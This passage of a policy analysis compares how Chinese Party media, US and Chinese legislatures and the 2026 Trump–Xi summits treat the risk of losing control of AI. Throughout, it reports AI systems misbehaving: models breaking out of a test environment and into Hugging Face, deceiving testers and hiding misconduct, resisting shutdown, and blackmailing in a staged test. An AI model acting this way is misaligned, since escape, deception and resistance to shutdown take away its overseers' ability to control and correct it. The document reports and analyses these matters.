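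He wanted an international institution with the power to act, and he warned against an arms race. He ended with a suggestion that none of the other texts makes, that it would be better to slow down slightly and get the foundations of safety right.

The interview is expert comment in a very prominent place, in which a named journalist, Peng, asks the questions and Zeng gives the warnings. Peng's title, 本报评论员 ("this newspaper's commentator"), makes the interview easy to overrate because the newspaper also signs its high-ranking commentator articles that way. Expert comment can still matter because, as Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out, Chinese policy does not all come down from Xi, and intellectuals help to inspire and frame it.

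Five weeks later the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily published excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. The English version keeps the advice to slow down but omits the findings about deceptive models and the sentence that names loss of control as the core risk. In the Chinese version, Zeng assigns a special responsibility to "developed countries" with advanced technology. The English version assigns it to all countries with advanced AI, which would include China. The stronger warning appeared in Chinese, which suggests that the interview was not mainly for show abroad, though the editors may only have been saving space in the English version.

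### Qiushi's website on the Hugging Face break-in

On July 24, three days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Qiushi's website published a commentary under the byline Zhong Yan (钟言). In the headline, Zhong asks who should take the blame for AI that may get out of control. Zhong begins by saying that something people have long feared has finally happened, and compares the models to a pupil who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

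Zhong then explains how a system with no ill will could do this, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a system would take more and more of the world's materials, land and energy because they help with the task. People can therefore give an AI only safe instructions and still get a dangerous result, because the system may combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined.

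Zhong's account explains the mechanism more clearly than anything in Xi's speeches or China's diplomatic texts, and it doesn't involve criminals. It is also awkward for Beijing, though Zhong doesn't mention this, because China's content rules cover what a model generates rather than the series of actions it takes.

Zhong reports that foreigners disagree about whether the risk is real. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate, told a Shanghai conference in 2025 that the chance of a complete loss of control was 10 to 20 per cent. Elon Musk warned that AI might escape human control and threaten human survival. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who are worried, writing that more and more people see loss of control as a "real" risk and no longer as science fiction.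 Zhong's claim is about opinion and Hinton's figure is a personal estimate, so the break-in is the only evidence the commentary offers.

Zhong's answer to the question in the headline is the United States. Zhong criticises the European Union for rules so strict that they hold back innovation, and the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety. Zhong offers the break-in as proof of the criticism of the United States. Washington indeed had no rule requiring OpenAI to contain its models during tests, but China's own guidance on containment was also voluntary, and reports about Kimi K3, a Chinese model, soon followed.

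Zhong rejects giving up the development or use of AI. The closing paragraph repeats Xi's July wording on human control. It also repeats, almost word for word, the Shanghai chair's statement's requests that companies be prudent and that agents have clear limits. Zhong therefore uses the break-in to illustrate a policy that Beijing had announced a week earlier, and does not propose changing it.

### "Fearmongering" in September

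Other writers who explained Xi's speech that summer focused on more familiar problems. In a People's Daily article of August 20, Wei Liang noted that the length of software task that the best AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. But the risks Wei listed were blurred responsibility between people and machines, bias, deepfakes, failures in critical infrastructure, emotional dependence on chatbots, unsolved problems of "value alignment", lost jobs and inequality. Six days later, in the same newspaper, Chen Zhimin took Xi's phrase about human control to mean that algorithms must not replace people's value judgements and that nobody should use AI to manipulate society. Neither passage explains that a model might resist its operators.

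In September, American AI companies began to warn loudly of human extinction, and Chinese readers heard about it as foreign news. According to a translation by Cowhig (2026), the Global Times, a Party tabloid, relayed an American report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that the warnings drew attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

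Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. In an earlier Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Thorbecke argued that Beijing's more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI under his own name that month. The headline of a China Daily opinion piece, *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), sums up the preferred answer to the American companies.

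The Party's theory journal printed a warning about human survival, which few people would have expected after September, even though it is possible to reject a slowdown and still recognize the danger.

### The sentence in Qiushi

The November essay appeared in issue 22 of the CCP Central Committee's journal, Qiushi, which put it online on November 16. It is about the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, and the byline is Qing Yuan (青原). The key sentence begins 更令人警惕的是, and in full it means:

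Chinese Party media warned in 2026 that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. They also warned that during an intelligence explosion, AI may develop goals that do not match human expectations, and that major safety risks may threaten human survival.

Qing Yuan is more certain about some parts of this than others. He writes that the signs "already" exist (已有), that mismatched goals are possible (有可能), and that there may "even" be a threat to survival (甚至可能). The essay gives no example of the signs, but Qing Yuan probably had in mind cases like those in reports TC260 had collected two months earlier, of models that did not stop when told to or broke out of test environments. The essay never uses the usual Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, although Xi had used it in July.

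The term 智能爆发 could mean an "intelligence explosion", which researchers use for a process in which AI improves AI, each version helps to build a better one faster, and people soon fall far behind. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst", which could mean only very fast progress. The rest of Qing Yuan's essay favours the stronger meaning. Qing Yuan writes that AI can iterate on its own, and that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution" (自我进化) that ordinary evaluations can't predict.

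China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally, and the ambiguous word 安全 appears in this sentence too. But the word can hardly refer to censorship or social order here, because the danger described is a machine whose goals diverge from what people expect so far that it endangers humanity.

The sentence about runaway AI is one of nearly 70 in the essay. Earlier in the same paragraph, Qing Yuan describes fake recordings of politicians, criminals who use AI to attack city water and power systems, and military algorithms whose mistakes could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan calls runaway AI "even more alarming", but the next sentence concludes only that such risks cross borders and no country can handle them alone. The essay then moves on to inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87 per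 cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. It later covers slow negotiations, competing international forums and rules that nobody enforces.

Qing Yuan also complains that "certain countries" have made it harder for major powers to cooperate on military AI, open source and joint risk assessment by repeatedly imposing export controls. Of these, joint risk assessment would help most against a runaway model, and Qing Yuan in effect blames Washington for its absence.

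Qing Yuan's remedies are far milder than the warning. They include better tools for detecting risks, room for industry to experiment, help for developing countries, and unspecified safety "red lines", but not slowing AI development. Qing Yuan also repeats Xi's words on monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control. Because the major powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan says they should build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and public services. This is normal in diplomacy, but it is an odd approach if models are already breaking free of human constraints, because it leaves the most urgent subject until last.

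| | January 9 | July 24 | November 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet | People's Daily, page 7 | Qiushi's website | Qiushi, issue 22 |
| Whose view | Zeng Yi, a named researcher | Zhong Yan, no post given | Qing Yuan, no post given |
| How people lose control | Ability magnifies a small error in the AI's goals | AI pursues one goal through many small steps | AI forms its own goals in an intelligence explosion |
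| Present-day evidence | Models that deceive and hide misconduct | The Hugging Face break-in | "Signs", without examples |
| Slowing down | Better to slow down slightly | Rejects giving up AI development | Not mentioned |

### Who is speaking

An article in Qiushi outranks one on its website because space in the journal is scarcer and its editors are more selective. Readers abroad can easily confuse the two because both carry the journal's name. Writers can respond to the news on the website within days, as Zhong did. Neither kind of article is an order to any ministry.

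The byline, 青原, is harder to interpret. It looks like a pen name, but it has no obvious link to Qiushi and could belong to an editorial team, a group in some ministry or a single writer. Qiushi's best-known pen name for an official writing team is 秋石 (Qiū Shí), which sounds almost like the journal's title, and an essay signed that way would clearly represent the journal's view.

Some hints suggest that the journal stands behind the text. On November 27 its website reran most of the essay as three separate items, and the first includes the sentence on human survival unchanged. The two people credited with planning these items, Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, had also edited Zhong's commentary in July. The editors had eleven days to reconsider the sentence and kept it. But they did not single it out, since the second item, about the shortcomings of global governance, repeats the complaint about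 export controls, and the third repeats the remedies. The reprint is also weak evidence of a new Party line. Wang, the analyst of Party language, proposes a test that would require the phrase to appear in major Party documents and to be used by other officials.

### How people read the essay

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the November warning in the Party's main theory journal the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. Two earlier warnings had less official authority. Zeng spoke of irreversible danger in the People's Daily in January, but he was speaking for himself. TC260, which added threats to human survival to its framework in September, is a technical committee. The journal did not attribute its warning to an outside expert.

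jacquesthibs adds that others may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, particularly as it doesn't call for a slowdown. The two readings are compatible, but the second describes the practical side better, because every remedy that touches on control was already in Xi's July speech. The essay does change what a cautious official can safely say. After November 16, a Chinese regulator who wants to raise the possibility of extinction can quote Qiushi instead of Hinton.

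The science writer Fang Shimin wrote in October that the American debate about whether AI might wipe out humanity could never take place in China, because the authorities would not allow it and everyone from top to bottom was too excited about AI. Fang blamed commercial interests and the wish to beat America. This looks too pessimistic, since the Party press had printed such a warning in January and did so again six weeks after Fang's article. Fang is closer to the truth about open debate, because Qing Yuan's warning does not criticize Chinese companies or Beijing's plans to spread AI.

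Opinion among Chinese specialists is less uniform than Fang suggests. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), published three days after Fang's essay, described official pushback against a slowdown. But it found that China's technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of the idea without rejecting it outright.

Chinese developers talk openly about building the kind of self-improving AI that worries Qing Yuan. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to make better AI, "a very plain idea", and the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Nothing in Qing Yuan's essay would require Zhipu to change that plan. jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence, which might explain why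 self-improving AI alarms them less than it does Qing Yuan.

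## Congress and the National People's Congress on uncontrollable AI

Members of the US Congress introduce thousands of bills in every two-year term, and most never get a vote. Any member can write one, so a bill may reflect only its sponsors' views. In China, ministries prepare most draft laws, and the Party leadership settles the main questions beforehand. The National People's Congress (NPC) has almost 3,000 deputies, who meet for about a week each March, and its smaller Standing Committee passes most laws between those sessions. A Chinese bill that reaches a final vote almost always passes, so the decision to schedule it is more informative than the vote.

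By December 2026, neither legislature had passed a law that names loss of control over AI. American legislators had written several detailed bills about it but had not enacted any of them. China's leaders had planned a general AI law but then took it off the schedule.

### A Senate bill with seven kinds of lost control

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on September 29, 2025. Under their definition, a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

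- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- changes operating rules or safety limits without authorisation
- operates beyond the intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

A chatbot that answers in French after its user asked for English would meet the first condition. The sixth is much closer to what worries researchers. The senators defined "scheming behavior" separately, as deceiving the people in charge, for example by hiding the system's true capabilities. The bill names several mechanisms and covers weapons and foreign adversaries in a different clause, but it puts trivial faults and the gravest ones under one heading.

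The loose wording would cause few problems in practice, because a loss of control would not trigger any penalty. The definition would only determine what data the Energy Department collects. The department would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, would have to join and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

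However, a developer only has to take part to comply, so it could still release a model that failed every test. The ban also covers only models that leave the developer's custody, so it would not stop a company from using an untested model in-house.

Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have intended the programme as a first step. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Their definition of superintelligence is less demanding than the ones researchers usually use. It covers AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, works alone for long periods and could alter itself to get around human control.

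The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and it had not become law by December 2026. Hawley was still promoting it that September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up".

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed House bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws. According to the legal research group LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to join. They published a 269-page draft in June 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far.

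The sponsors introduced the part on frontier models on July 23 as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In the announcement *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment". The break-in helped the sponsors argue for the bill but did not prompt it, since the June draft already required companies to report serious incidents.

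Loss of control appears twice in the definitions. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or "evading control" of its developer or user. The dollar figure is close to Apollo Research's $1.4 billion threshold between a deviation and loss of control proper.

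The second definition, "critical safety incident," has no such threshold. It includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model. It also includes a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Developers would have to report an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify on a natural reading of "loss of control," though a company's lawyers could dispute that because the bill does not define the term.

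The other duties increase with the size of the developer. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual outside audit. It would also have to send the department a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Trump's June order has no equivalent duty, even though OpenAI's prototype was an internal model when it escaped.

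The very largest developers would also need a licensed outside assessor, who would judge whether their safeguards were adequate as well as whether they kept their own promises. The test of adequacy is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and size. The bill gives no formula, but the simplest version would be

B > p × L,

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss if it happens. Suppose an assessor put the probability at 1 in 10,000 and the loss at $10 trillion. Then

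p × L = 0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion,

and a model that promised more than $1 billion in benefits would pass. Companies can estimate their revenue fairly well, but nobody can measure the probability of a runaway AI with any precision, and there is no accepted price for human extinction. An assessor who worried about loss of control and one who didn't could apply the same test to the same model and reach opposite results.

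The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

After the break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, another co-sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill, Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. He also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to two committees on July 23, and it had not become law by December.

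### The fight over state laws

California already has a law on models that escape control. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and Obernolte and Trahan largely copied that wording. Congress has tried several times to override such state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Republican leaders dropped a similar plan from that year's defence bill. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and other officials to withhold some federal funds. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* explains that an order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding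 state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and Transformer noted that the clause might also displace some child safety laws. On loss of control, the federal bill is stricter than the California law it would probably displace, so the strongest objection is that states could not tighten their rules during those three years.

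| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Seven kinds of behaviour, some trivial | Any "loss of control", undefined | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Main duty | Join federal testing | Publish a framework, report incidents, pay for audits | Publish a framework, report incidents |
| Time to report an incident | None set | 72 hours | 15 days |
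| Fine | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Status in December 2026 | Not law | Not law | In force since January 2026 |

The Hugging Face break-in would not count as a loss of control under SB 53 because nobody died or was hurt. SB 53, a California law, is the only binding American text of the three.

### Why the bills stalled

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that eleven bills had cleared a committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, included only one bill that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN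 Act on intimate images published without consent.

The bill aimed most directly at loss of control came from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, a power that neither Biden's order nor Trump's gave to anyone. Like the circuit breakers in TC260's framework, a kill switch would be less effective against a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

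Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies "can self-regulate". He also said America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, although neither the FRONTIER Act nor Hawley's bill contains one. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call found no bill with enough support to pass, and several senators said the subject hardly came up at a Republican policy lunch that week.

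Party leaders also had ordinary political reasons to wait. In June, Transformer reported that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections, and that Republican leaders were sceptical. The failure of these bills is therefore poor evidence that most members dismissed the risk.

### From a hearing to the defence bill

Some members of Congress had discussed loss of control well before any model broke out. On June 25, 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians". It was mostly about staying ahead of China, but Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI, possibly the United States, could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said neither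 American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe.

One witness was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. One of the company's models had recently resorted to blackmail in a staged test, and Clark told the committee that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail people. The hearing did not oblige anyone to act, but it shows that members could raise the subject during a debate about beating China.

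Two months later the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, filed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a proposed addition to the annual defence bill. It covers loss of control more thoroughly than any of the later bills. It would have required the Pentagon to assess the dangers of "uncontrolled or misaligned" AI, including systems that deceive people or improve themselves. The Pentagon would also have had to hold war games about a crisis involving such AI and plan how to work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters.

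Moolenaar also wanted the Pentagon to study what China was doing to prevent loss of control and what Party leaders thought about the risk. In the same amendment, he asked for the best ways to disrupt Chinese AI projects. He evidently saw runaway AI as both a real possibility and a subject for intelligence work against a rival.

Congress enacted a much narrower provision, which became law on December 18, 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the text. The Pentagon must set up a committee of its most senior officials to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence. Among other tasks, the committee must assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" and propose guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" as far as practical. The section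 does not use the words "uncontrolled" or "misaligned".

Congress even softened the name of the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" that Senator Mike Rounds had proposed in *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), dropping "General" and adding "Futures".

The section is still the closest thing to a federal law on loss of control, because an official who cannot override an AI system has lost control of it. It requires the committee to meet at least once every three months and send Congress a report by January 31, 2027, but gives it no staff or money of its own. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline, that the Pentagon had set up the committee, though the law did not require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans.

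Another section of the same law requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon already uses. Officials have until June 2027 to develop the method and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems. They can exclude systems still in research or testing, and those with fewer than 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that these exclusions could cover some of the most powerful systems.

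The law also requires security standards for the Pentagon's AI. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) links the act to loss of control by arguing that an enemy who tampers with a model could shift its goals away from what commanders intended. This is plausible, but the standards would do less about a model that went wrong without tampering.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He thus acknowledged that AI might not do what people intend, and accepted that risk for the sake of speed. A steering committee without a budget is unlikely to change Pentagon leaders' priorities.

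In June 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, proposed a legally binding restriction on AI that could escape human control. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), filed for the next defence bill, would forbid the Pentagon to spend money on an advanced AI system that can resist shutdown, deceive those in charge or copy itself without permission. Failed attempts would also count. The definition of "advanced" starts at 10^23 operations, and Meta's largest model of 2024 used about 380 times as many. Because laboratories have reported leading models resisting shutdown in tests, the ban might rule out much of the best AI available to the Pentagon. Giving up those systems would have been strong evidence that Washington takes the risk seriously, but the sacrifice also helps explain why the amendment would be hard to pass.

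A member who files an amendment is only asking the House Rules Committee to allow a vote on it. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the new defence bill by mid-October. The drafts that Basumallik and colleagues examined in July included provisions on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon and rules to preserve human command over autonomous weapons. The weapons rules concern command over the use of force rather than loss of control.

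### What the November election changes

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then die, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will have to reintroduce them. Johnson will no longer decide which bills reach the House floor. Maria Cantwell, who wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

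In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas may matter sooner than new laws, because a committee can use them to demand documents about an escaped model without the president's consent, while a law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The limit on state laws was part of what made the FRONTIER Act acceptable to Republicans, so a Democratic version without it might pass Congress and then be vetoed.

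### China's postponed AI law

China's cabinet, the State Council, included a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans among the bills it intended to send to the NPC's Standing Committee. The new plan in May 2025 omitted the bill and referred only to advancing legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee's own plan for that year likewise left AI legislation at the research and drafting stage.

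A few months after DeepSeek's success, officials went from promising a particular AI bill to promising work on AI laws in general. A likely explanation is that Beijing did not want to write rules for a fast-moving industry into a statute, since ministries can change their own regulations much more quickly. Officials had not necessarily become less worried about AI, as Xi had told them in April to speed up work on AI laws.

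Chinese scholars had already written drafts that such a bill could have used. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in 2023 that would put the riskiest kinds of AI on a "negative list" and require a licence for them. In 2024 a group led by Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, proposed extra duties for "critical" AI, a category that could include the most powerful general models. Both drafts covered human oversight of AI, but neither has legal force. A licence requirement could in principle keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, which the reporting duties in the American bills would not do by themselves.

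The Standing Committee passed one article on AI, a new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, on October 28, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the article, the state is to support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power; improve ethical norms for AI; strengthen 风险监测评估和安全监管 ("risk monitoring and assessment and safety supervision"); and use AI to improve cybersecurity.

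Article 20 gives regulators a statutory basis for supervising AI risks, but it places the duty on "the state". The article itself sets no test for companies and no penalty, and it doesn't mention human control or loss of control (失控). It covers risk in a single clause, after the provisions on promoting AI.

The rest of the Cybersecurity Law would still cover some consequences of a runaway model. Network operators must have emergency plans and report security incidents, so a Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would have to report a break-in whether a person or a model carried it out. It is less clear that a developer would have to report a model that deceived its testers but damaged nothing.

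The full NPC approved the five-year plan in March 2026, including the passage on managing AI risks throughout a system's life. A plan like this commits ministries to a direction and gives them something to report on, but a regulator cannot fine a company for breaking it. On November 3, the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* on the news site ifeng (November 2026). The promise repeats the plan's language but adds urgency. Because the agency cannot pass laws, the more reliable sign of legislation would be an AI bill back on the State Council's list or the Standing Committee's agenda.

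The NPC can act quickly when the leadership wants it to. It ratified the agreement on China's new AI organisation three days after the planning agency's statement and less than four months after the signing. Gridlock therefore cannot explain China's lack of an AI law, though it partly explains Washington's. Beijing has chosen to rely on ministry rules and voluntary standards, which it can tighten without a vote. This choice is compatible with taking loss of control seriously, but so far it has left Chinese developers with no statutory duty that explicitly refers to that risk.

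## What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. After the Washington summit, both governments recorded agreements to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. After Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that humans must be involved in major military decisions, but China's summary of the meeting does not mention this. None of these agreements mentions loss of control, though the incident channel could cover it.

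### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Biden administration raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American technology restrictions. The two delegations issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

Six months later, on November 16, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise concerns who gives the order, so it does not address loss of control. It created no inspections or follow-up body. But both governments included it in their own summaries of the meeting, which makes it a useful standard for judging the military agreement Bessent described in 2026.

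The talks lapsed after that. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents involving frontier systems multiplied. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to restart government talks on AI. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced this on May 19, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of developing and governing AI for the good of humanity, but gave no date or agenda for the talks.

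By July the plan was more definite. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would discuss the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models and the tensions caused by the AI race. The report appeared on July 21, the same day OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot be why the two governments decided to talk, though it gave them a new example to discuss.

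The talks took place in New York on September 20, as part of a trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the American one with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI only one sentence, at the end. Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

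### Two records of the Washington summit

In his opening remarks at the White House on September 24, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control and serves the well-being of the people", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes the summit as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

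Xi had used the same wording in Shanghai in July. He again applied it to AI in general, but he did not repeat his July phrase about preventing loss of control. The new element was that he publicly asked the American president to share responsibility for keeping AI under control.

Trump had already told the public not to expect much. In the post that morning about leaving AI where it was, he added, "That is China's position also," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). This was true only in that Xi had not asked anyone to slow down. Xi had called for new laws and better safeguards in July, and his remarks at the White House were consistent with that.

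The two governments published their lists of results over the next two days. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. The two countries would set up an "AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

The American record is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), matches the Chinese text almost word for word, so the two delegations probably negotiated it line by line. The main difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" wherever China wrote "AI".

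The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's new name for AI. China's list doesn't include this agreement, and Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". This discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about other agreements that only Washington has announced, even though the name itself has no bearing on safety.

Trump quickly made clear that he thought he had conceded little. On September 26, hours after the White House released its list, he told reporters that the United States would not put "brakes" on AI. Asked about working with China on AI, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). His remarks did not contradict the agreement, because an incident channel doesn't require either country to open its laboratories. But they fit badly with the exchange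 of testing methods that Bessent proposed six weeks later.

Chinese officials spoke more warmly about the results. Beijing called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). On October 23, Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated Xi's words on human control to two American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman. Wang also wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month earlier at the United Nations, Trump had rejected global rules for AI.

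### What the incident channel would have to do

The channel is the most practical thing the two leaders agreed, but neither government has explained when it would use it. Berkowitz notes that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify a call or what information the caller would have to give. Seven weeks later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

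The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack unless governments share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how that could happen. Twelve days passed between the start of the intrusion and OpenAI's admission. If the agents had broken into a Chinese cloud company instead, Beijing would have seen an automated attack by an unknown intruder during that time. Investigators who traced it to American servers would have had good reason to suspect the US government. A call from Washington on the first day could have removed the suspicion, if Washington knew what had happened and Beijing believed the explanation.

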